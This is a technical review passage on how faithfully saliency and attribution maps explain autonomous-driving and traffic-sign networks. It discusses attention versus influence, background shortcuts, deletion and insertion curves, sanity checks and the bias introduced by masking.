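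The attention a position receives can differ from its influence on steering. Suppose a simplified network computes the steering angle as the sum of α(i) × s(i), where α(i) is the attention weight of position i and s(i) is the steering signal in its features. A bush with α = 0.6 and s = 0 is six times as bright on the attention map as a lane line with α = 0.1 and s = 5°, but the bush contributes nothing to the steering angle, while the line contributes 0.5°.

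The result also depends on how the analyst masks the bush. Setting its attention weight to zero leaves the steering at 0.5°. If the analyst instead blacks out the bush's pixels, the network recalculates its attention weights, which must again add up to 1. If the bush's weight falls to zero, the lane line's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.25 and its contribution rises from 0.5° to 1.25°. The bush then appears to influence the steering, although its features carry no steering signal. Kim and Canny's introduction describes the first procedure, and their method section describes the second.

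Their criterion also differs slightly from influence, because they measured whether masking a region made the prediction worse rather than whether it changed the prediction. If the human steered at 3° and the network at 5°, masking a region might move the network to 1°. The error would be 2° both before and after, so the region would count as irrelevant even though masking it changed the steering by 4°.

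The filter would also discard both lane lines if either one was enough to steer by, just as single-patch occlusion missed the van's two tail lights. The 62% and 58% are therefore inexact measures of irrelevant attention, and regions that received little attention went untested. The main result still holds. A separate test is needed to show whether a bright area on an attention map affects the steering. Later work tried to improve attention itself, and *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) aimed for maps that represent causal relationships between the input and the driving behaviour.

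### Marking objects instead of pixels

A map of scattered pixels can be hard to interpret, so some researchers assign one score to each object, such as a vehicle or a traffic light. Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues compared the two approaches in a 2024 conference paper, *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their three networks take two consecutive frames and predict whether the car could accelerate, steer left or steer right. The dataset contains 500 such clips.

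The object-level method masks the box around each object and scores the object by how much the prediction changes. The pixel-level methods were Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and plain gradients. To compare them, Zhang and colleagues masked the part of each image that each map marked as most important, keeping the masked area equal, and measured how similar the new predictions were to the originals. They plotted this similarity for masked areas of up to 60% of the image and used the area under the curve as the score. A score of 60 would mean that masking did not change the predictions, and a lower score suggests a more faithful map.

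| Network | Object-level | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN-18 | 30.94 | 32.01 | 41.10 | 44.27 |
| LRCN-50 | 40.01 | 42.18 | 47.30 | 46.37 |
| 3D-CNN | 33.41 | 38.97 | 38.64 | 39.37 |

The object-level method did best on all three networks, though its lead over integrated gradients was small on two of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours this method, because the method ranks objects by the effect of masking them and the test then masks them. The comparison is also uneven because masking a box removes a whole car, while masking the same number of scattered pixels may leave the car's outline visible. A fairer comparison would add up the integrated gradients inside each box and mask the boxes in order of their totals.

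Five licensed drivers also rated how convincing the maps were, from 1 to 5. Across the three networks, object-level maps averaged between 3.52 and 4.20 and the best pixel-level maps between 2.99 and 3.43, though people may simply prefer neat boxes. Object-level maps are a poor choice for finding shortcuts because they can't show that a network relies on something outside the list of objects, such as the sky or the silhouette of a valley.

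Shi, Li and colleagues, in *Traffic Scene-Informed Attribution of Autonomous Driving Decisions*, examined a network that chooses between going forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. When they greyed out suspicious regions that other attribution methods had highlighted in their example images, the score for the chosen action often barely fell, and sometimes it rose. Their own method, which is related to integrated gradients, did better than six others on most measures. One of the six, SAMP, beat it when they removed the most important features first, scoring 0.125 against 0.136 (lower is better). Their method takes about 29 seconds per image, so they recommend it for analysis after the event.

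### Maps for planned paths in 2026

Current driving models often plan several seconds ahead using many cameras. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, who made their maps in order to predict planning errors, measure influence by how far the planned path moves. If y is the path for the full set of images, they score a set of regions S by

enough: −‖ y(only S visible) − y ‖

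needed: ‖ y(S removed) − y ‖

and search for regions that do well on a weighted sum of the two. The search treats the images from six cameras as one space. It ranks large groups of neighbouring regions first, then the smaller regions within each group.

On 1,000 samples, the resulting maps were more faithful than RISE maps for all three planners tested, by both insertion and deletion scores. For the planner UniAD, the maps had a deletion score of 0.154, compared with 0.340 for RISE (lower is better). As in the object-level study, part of this advantage arises because the search optimises nearly the same quantities that the test measures. The maps are also slow to compute, taking 174 to 1,270 seconds per sample depending on the planner.

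A single distance does not show the direction in which a path has changed. Moving every point one metre to the left or one metre forward gives the same distance, but the move to the left might put the car in the oncoming lane, while the move forward might be harmless. Reporting the sideways and forward parts separately would show whether a region affects the car's direction or its speed.

In November 2026, XPeng's Foundation Model Team published gradient-based maps in *TuringPAI* for a driving model that the Chinese carmaker plans to install in its vehicles. The model takes four frames from each of seven cameras and outputs 72 planned positions for the next 6 seconds. Its image encoder combines convolutional layers with a transformer, then compresses the result to roughly a thirteenth of the usual number of visual tokens, the units of image information passed to the language model. The team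 used integrated gradients to check whether the compressed version still responded to the same parts of the scene as the uncompressed one. The 2020 survey had found no notable use of such maps in end-to-end driving.

The team discusses two scenes and shows five more in an appendix. In a daytime left turn, the maps for both versions marked the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian near the crossing. At night, both marked the traffic light and the rear of the vehicle in front. The compressed version's maps tended to mark objects more tightly and the background less. In one view, its map also marked a road user at the front left who was less apparent in the other map. The team says this "may indicate an additional visual cue".

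The team describes this comparison as qualitative and did not mask or move any of the marked objects. Its driving tests are better evidence that compression preserved performance. The average and final position errors of the two versions differed by at most 1.2%, though this does not show which objects either version used. The maps are also hard to interpret because integrated gradients explain a single number, and *TuringPAI* does not specify how the team derived one from the 72 planned positions. The choice could affect the maps, since the forward distance after 6 seconds might depend on the traffic light, while the sideways position might depend on the lane lines.

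An engineer could check the maps by covering the cyclist in all four frames and every camera view, running the model again, and recording how far the path moved sideways and forward. The model plans 12 paths per second in the car, so testing ten objects in each of the seven scenes would take about 6 seconds at that speed.

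## Does the network use the object or its background?

Kim and Joe proposed trusting a network if the object had much more influence than the background. By this reasoning, a saliency map that marks the trees behind a cyclist instead of the cyclist suggests that the network is using a shortcut. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, tested this assumption on traffic signs. The background's share of the importance usually rose when the background held clues to the sign, but it also seemed to rise for a harmless reason, and accuracy barely changed.

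### Shortcuts and legitimate context

A shortcut relies on a spurious correlation, which *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) defines as an association in the training data that doesn't reflect a meaningful or causal relationship. But many associations between an object and its surroundings are meaningful. For example, wildlife warning signs stand beside rural roads because animals cross there. A network can legitimately use such context if the reason for the association still applies where the car will drive.

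Whether a sign's pole is legitimate context depends on the task. A pole helps a detector tell a traffic sign from a round sticker on a van, but it shouldn't help a classifier choose between "30" and "80", since both stand on the same kinds of pole. If the classifier responds to the pole, its training images may contain an accidental pattern. Engineers sometimes include the pole on purpose. The system in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) recognises 41 types of sign on in-car hardware. It widens each crop to include the sign's surroundings and mounting, both to help the classifier and to allow for errors in the detected box.

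The road under a car is useful evidence when the car is dark or half hidden, but a network that depends on the road may miss a car that has rolled into a field. A bicycle is more closely tied to a cyclist than the road is to a car, because a cyclist is by definition someone riding a bicycle. A network that did not use the bicycle would be worse at recognizing cyclists, although one that relied on it too heavily might classify someone pushing a bicycle as a rider.

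Even legitimate context can therefore cause errors. Engineers also need to know whether the network still recognises the object when its usual context is missing.

### Dividing the importance with a mask

To calculate how much of the importance falls on a sign, Sielemann and colleagues use a mask that equals 1 on the sign and 0 elsewhere:

share on the sign = Σ A⁺(p) × M(p) / Σ A⁺(p)

Here A⁺(p) is the attribution of pixel p with negative values set to zero, M(p) is the mask, and both sums run over the whole image. They call the result the pixel ratio, and it is 0.80 in their example image.

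A network that used only the sign would still score below 1. Sielemann and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP on a 7 by 7 grid of patches, each 32 pixels wide. If 60% of a patch is background, the formula assigns 60% of that patch's importance to the background, even if only the sign mattered. The score also depends on how much of the image the sign fills. A single value is therefore hard to interpret, and comparisons between networks are more useful.

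### Six datasets of the same signs

In real photographs, signs correlate with their surroundings, and researchers can't remove that correlation. Sielemann and colleagues therefore rendered their images by computer. They made six datasets, each with 82 German sign types (25 round, 25 triangular, 25 rectangular and 7 others) and 500 training and 600 test images per type, for 541,200 images in total.

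The backgrounds came from 140 panoramic photographs, half urban and half natural. In three "correlated" datasets, each sign appears where German traffic rules make it most likely, so a wildlife warning gets a natural background and a warning about children gets an urban one. In the other three, the program picks the background at random. Within each group, one dataset shows every sign from the front, and the other two vary the camera angle. The sideways angle has a standard deviation of 13.3° in the "medium" datasets and 26.6° in the "high" ones.

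On each dataset, the team trained ResNet50 and two sizes of the newer ConvNeXt. They then made SHAP and Grad-CAM maps for the same 16,400 frontal test images with correlated backgrounds. The table gives the average percentage of importance on the sign.

| Training data | SHAP, ConvNeXt-Small | SHAP, ConvNeXt-Tiny | SHAP, ResNet50 | Grad-CAM, ConvNeXt-Small | Grad-CAM, ConvNeXt-Tiny | Grad-CAM, ResNet50 |
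|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal, uncorrelated | 65.9 | 63.7 | 74.2 | 54.7 | 81.5 | 91.9 |
| Frontal, correlated | 63.3 | 61.9 | 73.1 | 58.7 | 68.7 | 90.4 |
| Medium, uncorrelated | 65.4 | 63.6 | 73.6 | 62.7 | 81.6 | 91.5 |
| Medium, correlated | 63.3 | 62.5 | 73.0 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 92.0 |
| High, uncorrelated | 64.4 | 64.3 | 73.7 | 56.1 | 84.4 | 92.0 |
| High, correlated | 63.9 | 62.9 | 74.1 | 51.1 | 76.7 | 91.6 |

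Training on correlated backgrounds lowered the sign's share in 15 of the 18 comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points with SHAP and 0.4 to 12.8 with Grad-CAM. This is fair evidence that the shares reflect a real difference in what the networks learned.

But the choice of method often made a much larger difference. For ConvNeXt-Tiny trained on uncorrelated frontal images, the share was 63.7% with SHAP and 81.5% with Grad-CAM. The methods also give opposite results for which ConvNeXt uses the background more. In all six rows, the larger network has the higher share on the sign with SHAP and the lower share with Grad-CAM. Sielemann and colleagues write that networks with more parameters use the background more. For the two ConvNeXts, this fits their Grad-CAM results but not their SHAP results.

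The 95% confidence intervals are narrow, at most ±0.35 points for SHAP and ±0.70 for Grad-CAM, but they cover only the variation between images. Each share comes from a single trained network, and training with different starting weights might produce a different share. The pattern across 18 comparisons is therefore better evidence than any one difference.

Sielemann and colleagues had also expected networks to rely more on the edges of signs when the camera angle varied, because the edges show how the sign is distorted, but they found no clear trend.

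### The effect of sign shape

When ConvNeXt-Small had learned all 82 types from the correlated dataset with medium camera variation, the share on the sign was 72.2% for rectangular signs, 64.7% for round ones and 58.3% for triangular ones. Differences in area may explain much of this. A triangle fills half of the box around it, a circle about 79% and a rectangle up to all of it, so an evenly shaded map would give the same order. The order also stayed the same when the team repeated the analysis with smaller patches, but this doesn't remove the difference in area.

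A second experiment avoids this problem by training new networks on signs of a single shape, either round, triangular or rectangular. The share on the sign rose in every case, by 2.7 to 8.0 points across the three designs, which is more than any effect of background correlation in the SHAP results.

Sielemann and colleagues suggest that a network facing several shapes uses a sign's outline to rule out some of the types. To find the outline, it must compare the sign with whatever is next to it, so the background gets some importance even though the scenery is irrelevant. This is plausible, but the single-shape networks also had only 25 types to learn and less than a third of the training images, which might explain the difference instead. Training a network on 25 types of mixed shapes would separate these explanations.

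### Whether accuracy suffered

The team tested every network on both kinds of background. The table shows ConvNeXt-Small's percentage accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | Uncorrelated test images | Correlated test images |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal, uncorrelated | 99.83 | 99.88 |
| Frontal, correlated | 99.80 | 99.89 |
| Medium, uncorrelated | 99.84 | 99.84 |
| Medium, correlated | 99.81 | 99.85 |
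| High, uncorrelated | 99.38 | 99.34 |
| High, correlated | 99.30 | 99.35 |

With frontal images, training on correlated backgrounds lowered accuracy by 0.03 percentage points when the test backgrounds were random, or about 15 of 49,200 images. When the test backgrounds were correlated too, it raised accuracy by 0.01 points, or about 5 images. Across all the networks, the gain never exceeded about 0.04 points.

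The gain was statistically significant in a permutation test (p = 0.0001). The test treated 54 pairs of results as independent, but it counted each training run twice, at its best point and at its end. The evidence is therefore weaker than the p-value indicates, although the direction of the gain was very consistent.

Sielemann and colleagues conclude that importance on the background is not harmful in itself and that engineers should investigate its cause. Their results support this, but the images were so easy to classify that they may hide the errors that relying on context can cause. For example, a sign's own features might add 8 to the margin in favour of the correct class and its usual background 2, making the sign's share 80%. In an unusual place, where the background subtracts 2 instead, the margin is still 6. If fog also reduces the sign's contribution to 1, the margin there falls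 to −1 and the network gets the sign wrong. Sielemann and colleagues recommend adding rain, snow and fog to the test images.

The rendering may also create a shortcut on the sign itself, because the panoramas light the scene as well as filling the background. Night scenes make up 13 of the 70 urban panoramas and 4 of the 70 natural ones, so a dimly lit sign in the correlated datasets is more likely to be an urban type. If a network used the sign's darkness as a clue, that importance would fall inside the mask and count toward the object.

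### Blur and camera angle

*Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2024) describes the earlier project that the rendering program comes from. The project's dataset contains 105,500 images, 500 for each of 211 German sign types. A neural network trained on more than 200 worn signs adds dirt and scratches. The program then places the sign in a scene, chooses a camera angle and lighting, and simulates camera faults such as wrong exposure, lens flare, noise and motion blur. It stores the settings for every image.

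The rendered images are fairly realistic. A ConvNeXt-Small trained only on rendered versions of the 43 sign types in the German benchmark classified 98.3% of the benchmark's real images correctly. One trained on CATERED, an older synthetic dataset, got 76.4% right. A network trained on the real images classified only 89.4% of the rendered ones correctly, perhaps because the rendered images cover more difficult conditions.

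Because the rendering settings are stored, an analyst can change one, render the images again and measure how the network's accuracy changes. Patch maps can't test the effects of blur, exposure or camera angle this way, because each affects the whole image at once. The dataset's paper reports such a test for motion blur, using a ResNet-18 trained on the real benchmark.

| Motion blur | Share of importance on the sign | Robustness score |
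|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Medium | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| High | 0.58 | 0.84 |

The robustness score comes from statistical tests of how often the predicted label is correct. The paper treats the share on the sign as a measure of how good the explanation is, an assumption later questioned in the background study. It concludes that blur worsens both the predictions and the explanations. But blur also smears the sign's edges into the surrounding pixels. If the mask follows the sharp outline, some of the evidence from the sign lies outside the mask, and the share would fall even if the network used the sign as before.

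They varied only motion blur in this experiment and left the other settings to future work. The background study adds some evidence about camera angle. With uncorrelated backgrounds in both training and testing, ConvNeXt-Small misclassified 0.17% of the frontal images (roughly 84) and 0.62% of those with high camera variation (roughly 305). Camera angle mattered far more than background correlation, but the maps could not have shown this because the team made them only for frontal images.

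### Context in street scenes

Crops of signs leave little room for context. Full street scenes have much more, and Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, developed a way to find the part of it that a segmentation network needs. They keep the object visible, replace everything else with a constant colour, and search for the smallest area of context that restores the original prediction. If M is the mask of restored context, they minimise

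λ × |M| + average over the object of max( 0, f(x) − f(x with only the object and M visible) )

where f is the score for the object's class and λ sets the penalty for a large mask. If the object is enough by itself, the mask can stay empty.

They first tested the method on a bias they had planted. Their images showed handwritten digits on two background textures, one above the other, and one texture always appeared with a particular digit. The networks learned this shortcut. The method placed over 90% of the context importance on the half of the image with the planted texture. Three gradient methods, including integrated gradients, placed about 50% there, which is no better than guessing.

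In a test on 500 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, 22% of the context importance fell on bicycles when the network correctly labelled a rider, and 10% when it mistook a rider for a pedestrian. The share on buildings rose from 11% to 24% when it made that mistake. For pedestrians, 3% fell on bicycles when the label was correct and 18% when the network mistook them for riders. In one image, the network labelled the upper body of a person with a pushchair as a rider, and the map highlighted the person's arms and the pushchair's handles. The network seems to use bicycles much as a person would, and sometimes to make mistakes as a result. The percentages alone don't prove that context caused the errors, because the misclassified riders may simply have had less of their bicycles in view.

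In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) erased one object at a time from photographs, filled the gap with plausible background and ran the network again. Removing a car noticeably changed the segmentation of the road in 21% of cases and of the pavement in 22%, even in parts of the picture far from the car. This dependence is clearly undesirable, but they consider some others harmless. For example, removing a plant affected the segmentation of its pot half the time, often because an empty pot looks like a bin.

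Results on unedited photographs support the same conclusion. The intersection over union for roads was 0.86 in pictures with cars and 0.68 in pictures without. For pavements, it was 0.67 and 0.40. When Shetty and colleagues added edited images to the training data, the scores in pictures without cars rose to 0.72 for roads and 0.46 for pavements, and removing an object affected the results for roads in at most 9% of cases and for pavements in at most 14%. Most of the gap between pictures with and without cars remained, so those without may also be harder for other reasons.

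Good test scores did not rule out such dependencies. In a related experiment with everyday photographs, their classifier for computer mice had an average precision of 0.88. But in over 90% of cases, it gave a higher score to a picture with the mouse erased than to one with the mouse present and another object erased.

Comparing edited versions of one picture is more informative than comparing different pictures. Vonder Haar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) compared different pictures in *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection*, using a detector of emergency vehicles. The detector found 34 of 54 vehicles in an ordinary test set and 40 of 48 in a set where every picture contained a building, so they concluded that buildings helped. But in a third set, where every picture contained both buildings and people, it found only 38 of 58. Each set had just 43 pictures, and the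 vehicles in the building set may have been easier to see.

*ContextShift* (2026) makes such tests more systematic by placing objects on backgrounds that range from typical to very unusual. It grades each pairing with a measure based on normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln( p(o, b) / (p(o) × p(b)) ) / ( −ln p(o, b) )

Here p(o) and p(b) are the shares of images that contain object o and background b, and p(o, b) is the share that contain both. If 20% of images contain a car, 10% contain a street and 8% contain both, the value is about 0.55. If only 0.2% contain both, it is about −0.37. Plotting a detector's accuracy against this value would show how quickly accuracy falls as the surroundings become less familiar.

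### Judging sign classifiers by eye

Recent sign research still uses a less formal approach. Zhao and colleagues' 2026 benchmark of 19 models includes Grad-CAM pictures for a few signs, with descriptions of what they show. They write that three convolutional networks consistently highlight the most informative regions, such as digits and symbols, while two lightweight models often focus on "incomplete or peripheral regions". They report no masks or shares of importance.

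The table shows these verdicts next to the accuracies, in percent, from the same paper. The last two columns come from the team's tests on held-out datasets.

| Model | Verdict on the Grad-CAM pictures | Main test set | Average of ten held-out datasets | Held-out Polish signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | Informative regions | 93.2 | 89.8 | 85.6 |
| ResNeXt50 | Informative regions | 94.0 | 90.9 | 85.6 |
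| EfficientNetV2 | Informative regions | 93.7 | 90.4 | 85.9 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | Incomplete or peripheral | 92.3 | 88.6 | 86.5 |
| MobileViT | Incomplete or peripheral | 92.8 | 89.3 | 85.5 |

The three models whose maps Zhao and colleagues judged more favorably are also more accurate on average. But ShuffleNetV2 was more accurate than all three on Polish signs, which is surprising if its maps show a real weakness. The accuracy scores may also have influenced the judgments, since Zhao and colleagues call the three models "strong CNN baselines" while describing the maps.

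"Peripheral" is also not necessarily a criticism, because the edge of a sign shows its shape, which helps to distinguish a warning from a speed limit. The team cropped the images closely to reduce the background, so the images could provide little evidence of whether the network relies on the scenery.

### What a share of importance can diagnose

A share is most useful for comparing two networks of the same design on the same images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes an audit of this kind. The audit ranks image regions by importance across a whole dataset, then compares the ranking for the network under test with the ranking for one trained on balanced data. If background regions rank much higher for the network under test, that network has probably learned to use them more. Sielemann and colleagues made essentially this comparison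 with their correlated and uncorrelated datasets.

*Lost in Context* (Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) also provides evidence that shares of importance can distinguish networks. It divided importance between objects and backgrounds in everyday photographs. For a ResNet50 trained on a small dataset, over 60% of the importance was on the background, compared with under 40% for one trained on a much larger dataset. Changing the backgrounds also reduced the first network's accuracy more, by an average of 14.9 points compared with 10.0 for the second.

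For a single network, the background's share of importance was much less informative. Replacing the backgrounds with those of randomly chosen classes lowered the larger-data ResNet50's accuracy from 95.9% to 83.8%, but the background's share barely changed. Even a plain black background received over 30%. A background share of 30% may therefore be meaningless, and a map can look the same whether or not the background causes an error. Misclassified images tended to have a background share about 20% higher, but this doesn't show that the background caused the errors.

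A high share on the object also can't rule out a shortcut that is missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes a network that learned to tell sheep from cows by a red patch the researchers had added to training images. It labelled a sheep without the patch as a cow, and a Grad-CAM map of that picture could not mark the patch because it wasn't there.

A sensitivity map that marks the background does not prove that the network uses a shortcut. *Feature salience* (2026) revisits a well-known case involving a network that separated horses from cars. A saliency map marked a photographer's watermark, and the researchers also found that the watermark appeared in only one class. The second finding was essential because a map may mark a feature because it stands out, whether or not it helps with the task.

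Changing the background and counting the errors is a more direct test, and it can take much less computation. Sielemann and colleagues needed 49,200 runs to test a network on one set of backgrounds. Their SHAP maps, with 1,000 samples for each of 16,400 images, took about 16 million runs per network. With real photographs, though, the engineer needs a mask for every object and has to check that the network isn't responding to the edges of the pasted cut-out.

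## Do the heatmaps report what the network uses?

A saliency map can be convincing and still be wrong about the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where faithfulness has legal consequences. This would apply to crash investigators who relied on a convincing but unfaithful saliency map.

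Kim and Joe judged the maps from five methods by eye, so their comparison mostly measured plausibility. If a network has a fault, such as responding to the wrong sign, a faithful map will look implausible, but engineers most need to see that map. Faithfulness is harder to test, because nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained network uses. Researchers have devised several indirect tests, but most have serious problems.

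### Deletion and insertion curves

The most common test removes pixels in the order the map ranks them. In the version by Petsiuk and colleagues, a program sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero, runs the network, records the response and repeats until the image is black. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the response against the share of pixels removed. A low score is good because it means the response fell quickly. The insertion test instead starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high score is good.

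Suppose a picture of a van has four regions of equal size, and the network's response is the sum of the values of the visible regions. The wheels add 0.5, the tail lights 0.3, the road 0.1 and the sky 0. Map A ranks the regions in that order, and map B ranks them in the reverse order.

| Test | Start | After 1 region | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
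| Deletion, map B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Insertion, map A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Insertion, map B | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.24 |

Map A scores better on both tests. The tests always agree when the response is a sum and both tests use the same filling, but they can disagree when one region can replace another. Suppose instead that the four regions are the left tail light, the right tail light, the road and the sky, and that either light is enough for a response of 1. A map that ranks both lights at the top has an insertion score of 0.875. So does a map that ranks the left light first and the right light last, because the left light alone brings the response to its maximum. Their deletion scores are 0.375 and 0.875, so only the deletion test shows that the second map missed a light. If the network needs both lights, only the insertion test shows this.

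Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels. They can't show whether a region with twice the shading has twice the effect.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a more basic requirement, that a map describing what a network has learned should change when someone destroys that learning.

They did this in two ways. In the weight test, they reset the network's weights to random values, starting at the output and working down layer by layer, and made a new map at each stage. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

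| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed: the maps changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Failed: the maps hardly changed when the weights were random |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Failed |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Mixed: the signs changed, but the outline of the object remained |

Guided backpropagation is the gradient method, except that it discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map.

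The result is mixed because integrated gradients multiply an averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the object's shape can be visible in the heatmap even if the gradients are meaningless. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. They also ran an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, and its pictures looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

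Kim and Joe did not run these tests, but part of the outcome follows from their formula. The hidden-layer distance does not depend on the output weights, so randomising the output layer would leave all the shading unchanged and could change only the hatching on decisive cells.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had confounded the results. One of the datasets was MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits on a blank background. With nothing else in the picture, even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, and a correct map of a trained network would highlight the digit too. The maps of the two networks can therefore match even when the method works properly.

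They therefore designed tasks for which the correct map should differ from an untrained network's map. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group of five classes. The maps for an untrained network marked both photographs, but for the trained network, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient marked only the espresso. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to images of digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both methods marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

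This is good evidence that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, though it consists mainly of example maps and covers only two methods. A map that looks the same for a trained and an untrained network still provides no evidence about the training, whatever the reason for the match. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) similarly argues that a failed test applies to one combination of method, network and task, and that no single test can establish that a method is valid in general.

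Road images include both kinds of picture. In the German benchmark, a large sign's box fills most of the crop, much like a digit on a blank background, so an untrained network might well produce a sensible-looking map. A street with two cars and a cyclist is more like the espresso and the baboon, so randomisation is more informative there.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the weight test to three detectors. They inspected maps for 15 detections and scored each combination of detector and method on six visual criteria, such as whether the map for the randomised detector still marked only the object. The highest possible score was 7.

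| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

They conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the method. The reason is clear for guided backpropagation, which discards negative values only at ReLU units (units that replace negative numbers with zero). EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so the method reduces to the plain gradient. In Faster R-CNN, randomising the weights produced a checkerboard pattern, which raised the numerical similarity between maps even when the pattern had moved. Fifteen detections scored by eye are limited evidence, but enough to show that engineers can't assume a method that passed on one detector will pass on another.

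### What a black square adds

Occlusion, deletion curves and most of the other tests in this field rely on removing pixels, but an image has no way to leave a pixel out. Something has to fill the gap, and a black square is itself an object that the network may never have seen during training. The change in the response therefore mixes two effects:

f(x) − f(black) = [ f(x) − f(road) ] + [ f(road) − f(black) ]

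Here f(black) is the response with a black square over part of the image, such as a wheel, and f(road) is the response with a matching piece of road there instead. If the logit for "vehicle" falls from 6 to 2 with the black square but only to 5 with the piece of road, losing the wheel accounts for 1 point of the drop and the blackness of the square for the other 3. This split is approximate, because a different replacement for the wheel could change it.

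Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the second effect on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. When they blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton", which suggests that it was classifying the pattern of black squares. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the picture. Its predictions also changed quickly when they removed the least important patches first.

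The bias also affected saliency maps. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps of the same images with eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions matched across colours hardly more than random selections would. They then removed the patches ranked highest by each of four maps: one made for that network, one for a copy trained from a different random start, one for a different type of network, and one that was random. The removals changed the network's answers at about the same rate for all four maps, so the deletion test could not distinguish a real map from a random one in this experiment.

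A convolutional filter needs a complete grid of pixels, so an analyst who removes part of a convolutional network's input image must fill the gap with other pixels. A vision transformer doesn't need this filling, because the analyst can leave image patches out of its input. Jain and colleagues found that leaving patches out removed most of the bias that filling introduces.

| Filling | What Jain and colleagues found | Likely problem in a road image |
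|---|---|---|
| Black | Strong bias towards unrelated classes | Can resemble a tyre or a shadow |
| Average colour, close to grey | Much the same as black | Nearly invisible on asphalt, conspicuous on a white van |
| Random colours | Much the same as black | Add patterns that no road has |
| Blur | Less bias, but people could often still recognise the blurred object | Leaves a large vehicle partly visible |
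| Content generated to match the surroundings | Not tested | May restore the missing tail light or add a new object |

Generated content looks the most natural, and Shetty, Schiele and Fritz used it when they erased cars from street scenes. It also changes what the test measures. If the generator restores a hidden tail light because the other one is visible, the network's response will not fall, even if the network relies on that light.

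Black cells are especially misleading on a dark road. In the network's first layer, replacing a pixel of brightness x with black changes a filter's sum by the filter's weight times x. For the same weight, covering sky with a brightness of 0.9 changes the sum nine times as much as covering asphalt with a brightness of 0.1. A map made with black cells therefore tends to overstate the importance of bright areas, regardless of what the network has learned. Blacking out a tyre or the shadow under a car hardly changes the image, so a pale cell there isn't evidence that the network ignores the tyre. White cells would have the opposite bias. Testing every cell in Kim and Joe's 8 by 8 grid with black, white and the average colour of the surrounding pixels would take 192 runs instead of 64. A cell that changes the decision with all three is much stronger evidence than one that changes it only with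 black.

The filling can also change what a network detects in the rest of the scene. Jain and colleagues blacked out the people in 21,634 photographs and compared the other objects each network identified before and after. ResNet-50's list changed more than the transformer's. In a street scene, a detector could therefore seem to use a pedestrian to recognise a parked car when it is only reacting to a black rectangle beside the car.

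### Retraining after removal

One way to make the filling familiar is to train the network on it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the photographs, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on altered images.

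Their benchmark, remove and retrain (ROAR), tests saliency methods by replacing the pixels each method ranks highest in every training and test image, then training five new networks from scratch and measuring their accuracy. A sharp fall in accuracy means the method found informative pixels. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of a map, did much better.

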